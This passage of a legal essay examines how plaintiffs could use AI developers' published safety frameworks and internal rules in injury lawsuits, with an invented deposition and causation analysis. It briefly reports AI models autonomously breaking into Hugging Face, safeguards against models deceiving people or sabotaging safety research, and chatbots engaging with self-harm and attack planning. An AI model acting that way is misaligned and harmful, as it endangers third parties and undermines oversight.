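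Under the older rule, a lawyer could ask whether the company had paused, or how many months had passed since the last assessment. If the company made the disputed decision after the rule changed, the plaintiff can still use the old rule to help show that the company knew of the danger and once thought the precaution was practical. The Raines make a similar argument about OpenAI's rules on self-harm. But Anthropic published reasons for these changes. It says testing every three months pushed its staff to test often instead of thoroughly, and jurors may find that sensible. The plaintiff would want to know whether staff gave the same reason in emails at the time.

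Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing what it changed in recent versions of its framework, so a lawyer can trace much of the wording before filing suit. For other developers, the lawyer may have to wait for discovery, and may not get some of the drafts even then. For example, OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, so the company could claim that its lawyers' advice about the wording is confidential.

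### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and build the most advanced models. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does to reduce them, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects its models from theft. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

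Developers covered by the law must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The largest developers' reports must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and much sooner if somebody is in imminent danger. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, but excuses some statements made reasonably and in good faith.

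New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Under both laws, the state attorney general brings the case. Neither gives an injured person a right to sue for a violation, although California lets employees sue if a developer retaliates against them for raising certain safety concerns.

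These laws are therefore useful to a private plaintiff mainly as a source of specific questions that dates and documents can answer. A lawyer can ask whether the developer published its report on time, what it wrote about outside evaluators, and when it told the state about an incident. A false answer about outside evaluators could also interest the attorney general, so the witness has another reason to be careful.

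California's SB 53 requires developers to describe what they do and then do it, but it doesn't set how safe their models must be. A developer whose framework says that it "may" consult outside experts can therefore comply without consulting any. Whether a breach violates the law can also depend on which document contains the promise. A breach of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework could violate SB 53 directly, because OpenAI identifies that document as the framework the law requires. If Anthropic breached its Responsible Scaling Policy, it might break only a voluntary promise, unless it had repeated that promise in its compliance framework.

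### A deposition about one discretionary clause

No AI developer seems to have faced questions like these in public yet, so this example is invented, and the likely answers are inferences from cases about company manuals. A developer's framework includes the sentence "We may seek outside expert review before release where appropriate." On June 10, the developer releases a model without an outside review of its hacking ability. In August, a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's network and lock its medical records. A nurse who can't see a patient's allergies gives the patient the wrong drug, causing brain damage. During discovery, the patient's lawyer finds a June 2 email in which one of the developer's safety researchers recommended a three-week review by an outside security firm.

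The lawyer deposes the developer's corporate representative:

1. Does the company agree that a developer should find out what a model can do before releasing it?
2. Was this version of the framework in force on June 10?
3. What is the sentence about outside review for?
4. What might outside experts notice that the company's own staff would miss?
5. If everyone misses a serious hacking ability, who could get hurt?
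6. Did this sentence require anyone at the company to do anything before the release?
7. How does the company decide whether an outside review is appropriate?
8. Where has it written that down?
9. Who decided not to get an outside review of this model?
10. On what date?
11. Which test results did that person have by then?
12. Had that person read the June 2 email?
13. Why did the company release the model without the review?
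14. Where did anyone record those reasons at the time?
15. What test result would have led the company to wait?
16. Did anyone run a test that could have produced that result?
17. Did the company get outside reviews of its previous two models?
18. What was different about this one?

The carmaker's representative had to admit that a report arrived in June, though the company's rule required it in March. This developer has no deadline to miss, so the lawyer can't finish with a question like "So the company did not follow its procedure, did it?" The lawyer instead asks questions to show how the company made its decision, or that nobody really made one.

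The witness has to say what the danger is when answering questions 3 to 5. A likely answer is that outsiders notice things insiders miss, and that an undetected hacking ability could harm hospitals, banks or power companies. This answer is useful to the plaintiff even though the clause is optional, because it helps show that the developer foresaw this kind of injury.

Question 15 may be the hardest to answer well. If no result would have made the company wait, the decision wasn't really a judgment about safety. If the witness names a result, the lawyer asks whether anyone looked for it. Suppose the witness says the company would have waited if the model had broken into a well-protected network without help. If staff tested the model only on simple practice networks, the witness has described a sensible rule but admitted that the company couldn't have known whether it applied.

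In its framework, OpenAI says that when it accepts a model's risks, it documents why, including foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might stop holding. A lawyer would first ask for that document. If it exists, it is evidence that OpenAI thought about the problem at the time. If not, OpenAI skipped a specific step it says it takes, however much freedom it had over the decision itself.

### "Did this sentence require anyone to do anything?"

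In Question 6, the plaintiff's lawyer comes close to asking whether the clause is binding but keeps the question factual, because the developer's lawyer would object to a question that calls for a legal conclusion. Either answer can hurt the witness.

If the witness says the clause did require something, the natural explanation is that somebody had to consider whether an outside review was appropriate. The lawyer now has a rule that isn't in the text, that the company must consider an outside review before each release, and jurors can check whether it did. If nobody discussed the June 2 email and the company has no record of a decision, it has broken a rule that its own representative described. The company would also find it hard to argue, even in New York, that merely considering a safety review is more than reasonable care requires.

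The same answer can help a developer that took the decision seriously. Suppose the head of safety wrote a two-page memo on June 5 explaining that the model had failed every time staff tested it against realistic hospital networks. The developer considered a review and had a reason for not getting one. The patient's lawyer would have to persuade jurors, probably through an expert, that the reason was careless.

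If the witness says the clause required nothing, the developer can't have broken it. But jurors will hear the company describe a safety measure in its published framework as optional. The lawyer will ask why the company published the sentence, and whether anyone told customers or lawmakers that outside experts check its models. The developer can fairly reply that the sentence contains the word "may" and anyone could read it. That reply is weaker if an executive had spoken as though the reviews always took place.

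Answering no may also weaken the developer's defense. Companies like to show jurors their frameworks as proof that they take safety seriously. A commitment is harder to use as evidence of care once the developer's representative has testified that it required nobody to do anything. The developer could still rely on the tests it ran, but jurors would then be judging those tests and not the framework.

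Many well-prepared witnesses would probably try an answer between the two: "It required us to use our judgment, and we did." If true, this is probably the developer's best answer. It also leads directly to the next eight questions, which are about what that judgment consisted of.

### Does discretion protect the company?

Discretionary wording protects a developer. Without a clear breach, the plaintiff has no short admission to play in the opening statement and may have little to show a judge who is considering summary judgment. Jurors have to follow a dispute about testing methods, and Friedman and Malone think that sort of complexity favors defendants. Developers also have good reasons to use such wording. Anthropic says it found specific lists of safeguards for future models "overly rigid", and a developer that promised one test in January might know of a better one by June.

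On the other hand, a company that follows a fixed rule can answer most questions by showing that it followed the rule. The delivery company's manager doesn't have to justify each morning's departure if the log is complete. A developer that left the decision to its own judgment has to explain that judgment, and jurors will consider its reasons as well as the result. If the developer in the example skipped the review because a three-week delay would have reduced its sales, Viscusi's experiments suggest that jurors might punish it for weighing sales against safety, even if economists would approve.

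Competition may be just as awkward a reason for going ahead. A developer could say that rivals were about to release equally dangerous models, so waiting would have protected nobody. Anthropic's policy allows a version of this argument but requires the company to write it down, along with what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Those records would show that the company hadn't acted casually. They might also contain a plain statement that its models posed a significant risk, since Anthropic promises to acknowledge such risks even when it thinks it adds little to them.

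Based on Jaeger's findings, jurors may care more about what other developers do than about any of these explanations. If most other developers get outside reviews before releasing a model with strong hacking abilities, the word "may" in one company's framework won't help that company much. If hardly any do, the plaintiff has a harder case, and the best comparison available is with the company's previous models, which questions 17 and 18 cover.

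Lawyers who write for companies have made a few predictions about such trials. Och's warning about self-imposed duties seems right for the 14-day wait or a required review, but it would be hard to apply to a sentence that begins "We may". Ulmer, Phillips and Walton expect early drafts of safety language to come out in discovery. Both predictions also promote careful legal advice, and neither is based on a verdict against an AI developer.

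The prediction about drafts may matter more for discretionary clauses than for firm ones. If an early draft of the invented framework read "We will seek outside expert review before release" and somebody later changed "will" to "may", the lawyer would ask who made the change, when, and why. Jurors can accept the explanation that outside reviewers weren't always available. But if the witness says the company didn't want to be held to the promise, the plaintiff gets a better clip than the original wording would have provided.

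## Where would the tactic fail against AI developers, and would it make their policies vaguer?

An embarrassing clip of a developer admitting that it softened a promise wouldn't be enough to win the case. The plaintiff would also have to show that the promise concerned the kind of harm they suffered and that keeping it would have prevented that harm. Jurors would see the clip only if the case went to trial.

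### Frameworks about other dangers

Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks", and other developers' frameworks have a similar purpose. Many people who sue AI companies have suffered a different kind of harm. By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over consumer harm and wrongful death (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Skipping a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons is weak evidence that the developer was careless with a suicidal user. Friedman and Malone would reject a rule requiring that test in such a user's case, because they want rules that exist to prevent the kind of harm the plaintiff suffered.

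The plaintiff can reply by taking the rule from a document that fits better, such as the developer's instructions on self-harm, and using the framework only to show what the company can do. A developer that sets danger thresholds and tests its models against them can presumably do the same for conversations about suicide, and the lawyer would ask why it didn't.

How a company tested a model may also matter, whatever its framework covers. According to Ramakrishnan, the Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to release its model a day before Google's. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health. If the Raines prove their allegation, a jury might think that a longer evaluation would have found the problem, even if the framework never mentioned suicide.

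### Would following the rule have prevented the injury?

In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to connect the injury to the careless part of the company's conduct. Suppose a developer skips a safety test and its model later gives someone dangerous advice. The plaintiff must prove both that the advice caused the injury and that the test would have led the developer to fix the model or hold it back. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose argument Ramakrishnan discusses, thinks the second point will often be hard to prove because AI models are opaque. He would make developers strictly liable, so that plaintiffs wouldn't have to prove carelessness.

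In the invented hospital case, where a criminal used a model released without an outside review, the plaintiff could fail to prove causation even if each step was likely. Suppose a review would have had a 70% chance of finding the model's hacking ability. If it did, the developer would have had an 80% chance of adding a safeguard, and that safeguard would have had an 80% chance of stopping the criminal. The chance of all three is about 45% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8), which is less than the "more likely than not" that the law requires.

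Real jurors rarely multiply probabilities. Ramakrishnan also replies to Weil that judges often require less proof of causation when a strict rule would leave deserving plaintiffs with nothing. For example, if a company failed to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the plaintiff would have heeded a warning. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain chose not to search for a crewman who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. The court ordered full damages, although the family couldn't prove that a search would have saved him.

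*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) may be the most useful precedent for plaintiffs. Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. This reasoning applies well to internal safety rules. If the developer's representative has testified that outside reviewers notice hacking abilities that staff miss, the company has explained why skipping the review made an attack more likely.

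Some courts are less generous to plaintiffs, as the Texas Supreme Court showed in *Werner*. AI models also change often, and Och warns that updates can make it hard to tell which version caused an injury.

### When someone else does the harm

A developer can also blame the person who misused its model. Besides its motion in the Florida State University case, OpenAI asked federal courts in December 2026 to dismiss suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that it has no "special duty to warn" like the one a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens someone. Och expects some courts to treat misuse as a break in the chain of causation and others to treat it as foreseeable.

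A safety framework can help the plaintiff here because it is partly meant to prevent misuse. A landlord who ignores a broken lock can be liable when an intruder attacks a tenant, because the lock is there to keep intruders out. Similarly, a developer that promised to stop its model from helping with hacking can't easily argue that a hacker's misuse was unforeseeable.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) objects that foreseeability hardly limits liability for a technology this general. People use intelligence for everything, so a developer could foresee almost any misuse. This is a good argument against holding developers responsible for every fraud planned with a chatbot, but it is weaker when the developer named a particular danger, tested for it and chose a safeguard against it.

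Sometimes the developer has no outsider to blame. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face. KQED reports that the intrusion involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a California law, AB 316, prevents companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from defending themselves simply by saying that it acted autonomously. A plaintiff hurt in such an incident would still have to prove negligence, but wouldn't have to overcome the argument that a human criminal was responsible.

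### Can the judge keep the framework out?

A developer could ask the judge to exclude its framework as confusing or unfairly prejudicial. The request would be reasonable in a suicide case, because the framework may discuss engineered pandemics and attacks on power grids, which have nothing to do with the death and might frighten the jurors. Jurors might also assume that any departure from the framework is negligence because California requires the company to follow it.

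The plaintiff's lawyer would do better to offer one relevant sentence than the entire document, and to explain what the sentence is meant to prove, such as that the company knew about a danger. The lawyer can also accept a jury instruction that the sentence is only evidence. If the judge still excludes it, the lawyer can ask the company's engineers what they tested and what they found, without mentioning the framework.

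### Cases that end before trial

AI developers have several ways to seek an early dismissal. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists four unsettled questions:

- whether a chatbot is a product or a service
- whether Section 230 protects AI companies
- whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output
- whether the usual test for a defective design can apply to a system when nobody knows exactly why it gave a particular answer

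OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software-based service" in the coordinated California cases. If the judge agrees, the product liability claims could fail.

Plaintiffs can guard against a ruling that ChatGPT isn't a product by also claiming negligence, which doesn't depend on that question. A widow suing OpenAI over the Florida State shooting has responded to the free speech defense by arguing that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. But if a judge decides that a developer owed the plaintiff no duty, even good testimony about its rules probably won't help.

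If a case reaches discovery, the rules may affect the settlement. National Law Review predicts that plaintiffs will seek internal safety evaluations and records of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It also predicts that a developer with documented, repeated testing will be much better off than one without. Some evidence may become public before trial. Bot Mutiny reports that a judge in the Tumbler Ridge litigation refused to keep all of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed and allowed only narrow redactions.

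### A suicide after months of chatbot use

Suppose a 19-year-old talks to a chatbot most nights for seven months and then dies by suicide. His parents sue the developer. The developer's safety framework deals with weapons, hacking and models that escape human control, so the parents can use little of it in their case.

They would do better with the developer's rules for how the chatbot should respond to signs of self-harm, and better still with an internal procedure for staff. Suppose the procedure required a person to review any account the system flagged three times in a week. The parents' lawyer could compare that rule with the company's records and find that the system flagged the account eleven times in the last week and nobody looked at it. A company representative would have as much trouble with that as the depot manager had with the blank log.

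The conversations would be good evidence. Yao treats the log of what a person and an AI system did together as the main evidence of where an interaction went wrong. In this case, the log would show when the young man first mentioned suicide, how the chatbot answered, and whether its answers changed over the months.

Causation would be the weakest part of the case. The log can't show what he would have done if somebody had reviewed the account. The developer would point to any earlier illness, trouble at home or at work, and each time the chatbot urged him to get help. The parents would need a psychiatrist to explain why it would probably have helped if a person had stepped in that week. Calabresi's reasoning would help them, because the company wrote the procedure for users in this sort of danger.

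### An attack with a newly released model

The framework is more useful to a plaintiff if a criminal uses a new model to attack a hospital, because it governs the decision to release that model. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it wrote that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, and that it was activating the associated safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. After that statement, an OpenAI representative could hardly testify that the company had not considered the risk of hacking.

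Finding a broken rule would be harder. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required. But as Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research on its own initiative. They might not have stopped a criminal who asked for help with hacking. Even if the Midas Project is right, the hospital patient would need to show that OpenAI broke a different rule, such as one about screening users or blocking dangerous requests. The disputed safeguards would be more relevant to an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

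The attacker's reliance on the model would be the hardest thing to prove. The patient would have to show that the attacker used this model, that it gave him help he couldn't easily have found elsewhere, and that the missing safeguard would have stopped him. If he used it through the developer's servers, the developer may have logs. If the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, there might be no record. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse reason to publish weights, which is the riskier kind of release.

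In lawsuits over some attacks, a company's rule about dangerous accounts may be more useful to plaintiffs than its release framework. A complaint over the Tumbler Ridge shooting alleges that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the shooter's account to the police. OpenAI says its reviewers didn't find the "credible and imminent planning" that its policy requires, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The words "credible" and "imminent" leave room for argument, but jurors could read the conversations and compare them with the policy, which is easier than deciding how much testing a model needed before release.

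### Would companies write vaguer rules?

After a lawyer uses its rules this way, a company might write fewer of them or replace "must" with "may". Some of Doug Marcello's advice to trucking companies in Lockridge's article encourages this. He warns against absolutes, because a manual that tells drivers never to make a U-turn will hurt the company if a driver had a good reason to make one. A careful editor would fix the rule by adding the exception, but someone in a hurry might just write "avoid U-turns where possible".

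Most of his other advice would make manuals shorter and more reliable. He tells companies to drop platitudes, date revisions clearly, review the manual every year, and keep only the rules they need and enforce. He also warns against quoting other safety publications, since a lawyer may argue that the company has to meet every standard in them. One company he knows has reduced its policies to six principles.

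Marcello's worst example shows that a company can give plaintiffs an argument by applying a good rule to too few people. A salesperson caused an accident while using a phone, and the plaintiff argued that the company knew the danger because it had a phone policy for its truck drivers. The company might have avoided that argument by having no policy, but Marcello recommends applying the policy to everyone and enforcing it.

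Och gives AI companies similar advice. She warns about self-imposed duties but says companies should still have AI policies. She says these policies should be realistic and set stricter requirements for greater risks, and companies should show that staff follow them. Following this advice could improve a policy by removing empty promises, but it could also remove an ambitious safety measure that staff would have carried out most of the time.

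Marcello and Och show what lawyers recommend, but not what their clients then wrote.

### What have AI developers changed?

Anthropic made the clearest change on February 24, 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause. GovAI reports two reasons, neither of which concerns lawsuits. Anthropic worried about less careful competitors, and it thought the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because the admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

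The old commitment was also less firm than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protections. The new version is more specific in places, with regular Risk Reports and a list of dated goals. GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but thinks it is better to be honest about limits than to retain promises that a company won't follow.

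Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework could let the company keep ambitious promises out of the document that the state can enforce. A separate document could also just make compliance easier to manage, and its existence alone doesn't show why Anthropic created it.

OpenAI came closer to using vague wording as a defense. When the Midas Project accused it of breaking its framework, OpenAI replied that the group had misread the text, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, it had tried to clarify that the extra safeguards applied only if a model had high hacking ability and could also work independently for long periods. Nolan reports that OpenAI said the model lacked this autonomy, but also said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

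Critics weren't persuaded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous" to him. The Midas Project said that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* notes that OpenAI itself acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that the safeguards might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

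In an injury suit, a lawyer could ask when OpenAI first adopted its narrower reading and who needed it. A reading the company had held for a year would help the defense, but one proposed a week before the launch would look like an excuse. A company that rewrites its rule after an accident may have more trouble. Rule 407 excludes evidence of later measures only if they would have made the injury less likely, so it wouldn't protect a change that loosened the company's rule.

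The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about compliance with SB 53, not an injury. Injury suits could plausibly make frameworks vaguer, but no developer appears to have said that it softened its framework because of them, and no researcher appears to have measured such an effect. Ramakrishnan makes the closest argument. He worries that suits discourage developers from investigating risks, because plaintiffs could use the developers' records to prove causation or win punitive damages. But he draws on experience with toxic substances, and his argument is about what companies investigate and disclose, not how they word their policies.

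Drafts would be the best place to look for evidence that the tactic makes policies vaguer. Researchers could compare successive versions of a framework with lawyers' comments on each one, although companies would probably claim that those comments are confidential. Researchers could also check whether developers that have faced injury suits changed "will" to "may" more often than developers that haven't.

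### Reasons to stay specific

Large developers can't avoid lawsuits by having no framework, because SB 53 requires one and New York's RAISE Act soon will too. The law firm ZwillGen warns that developers may now face civil liability for publishing misleading statements. That risk could encourage vagueness as well as honesty, because a vague statement is less likely to be false than a specific one.

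SB 53 also lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains. A developer could therefore keep detailed rules for its staff and show the public less. That may protect it from critics, but a plaintiff could still request the full text in discovery.

Customers and insurers may want more detail than the law requires. A hospital that buys an AI system will probably ask who tested it and what happens if it fails. An insurer has to estimate how likely a claim is, and a phrase like "appropriate safeguards" doesn't help much with that. Ball recalls that uncertainty about liability in the 1980s left vaccine makers, day care providers and others unable to afford insurance, or sometimes unable to get it at all. An AI developer with definite procedures might have an easier time getting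 insured, although its insurer's lawyers could still ask it to soften the public version.

Staff also need specific rules, because an engineer can't follow an instruction to act appropriately without knowing which test to run. And having no rule can look worse at trial than breaking one. If Aetna had actually lacked claim guidelines, as it first told Sherrie Ace's lawyer, it would have had to explain how it decided whether to pay disabled people.

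Developers sometimes ask for stricter law. Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said SB 53 should go further, although it had lobbied against the bill the year before. An expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. Whatever its motive, a company that only wanted to keep its duties vague would have little reason to ask for stricter rules.

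### Should the law shield internal rules?

Lawmakers could try to protect clear rules by keeping them out of injury trials. New York already excludes rules that demand more than reasonable care, and the Indiana Supreme Court gave the policy argument for such protection in *Wright*. A depot that checks its brakes on 95% of mornings is safer than one that never checks them, but only the first has a manual and a log that a plaintiff can use. If its rules were excluded, a company could set a demanding standard without worrying that each lapse would become evidence against it.

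But a shield would also let a company advertise a careful review, skip it, and keep jurors from finding out. Jurors would lose evidence of what the company knew and what precautions it could have taken. In AI cases, if Hurwitz and Lu are right, they might have little to replace it. A shield would need an exception for suits over misleading promises, where the promise itself is at issue.

A law excluding written rules from evidence might not fix the incentives either. If it still admitted test results and emails, a company afraid of lawsuits would have a reason not to run tests. If it excluded those too, many plaintiffs would have no way to prove negligence. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence suits expose dangerous conduct, and cites evidence that private lawyers have helped start car recalls. He would rather have the government or neutral experts check that developers are investigating risks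 properly.

He also proposes a change that would make internal rules less important to plaintiffs. If a model behaved much as a human wrongdoer would, such as by encouraging a child to kill himself, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without other proof that the developer had been careless. The parents of the 19-year-old might then be able to reach a jury without using the company's procedure for flagged accounts, though they would still want to use it as evidence of how badly the company had behaved. They would have to prove causation either way.

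Ball would protect developers much more broadly. Under his proposal, developers could choose to be certified by a government-authorized private body as meeting a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort suits over customers' misuse of their models. He compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators aren't liable when a caller defrauds someone. He also complains that juries award very different sums for similar harms and that only about half of the money paid in tort cases reaches victims.

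The comparison with telephones is limited because a phone company doesn't tell callers how to commit fraud, whereas an AI model can, and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball's shield wouldn't cover everything, since he accepts that a developer should be liable if its model escapes from a test and starts defrauding people. But the hospital patient would probably lose the right to sue a certified developer. Compensation would then depend on somebody catching the hacker and on the hacker having money.

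Certification might at least make the rules clearer, because an outside body would have to decide what counts as adequate testing. Ball wants several such bodies to compete, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Without those safeguards, a developer could choose the certifier with the vaguest standard.

A judge can give companies some protection without a new law by telling jurors that a company may aim higher than reasonable care, and that breaking its own rule doesn't by itself make it negligent. The patient could still use the rule as evidence, and the developer would get a fair chance to explain that the rule was stricter than the law. Some jurors will ignore the instruction, so a developer's lawyers may still prefer policies that say what the company "may" do.
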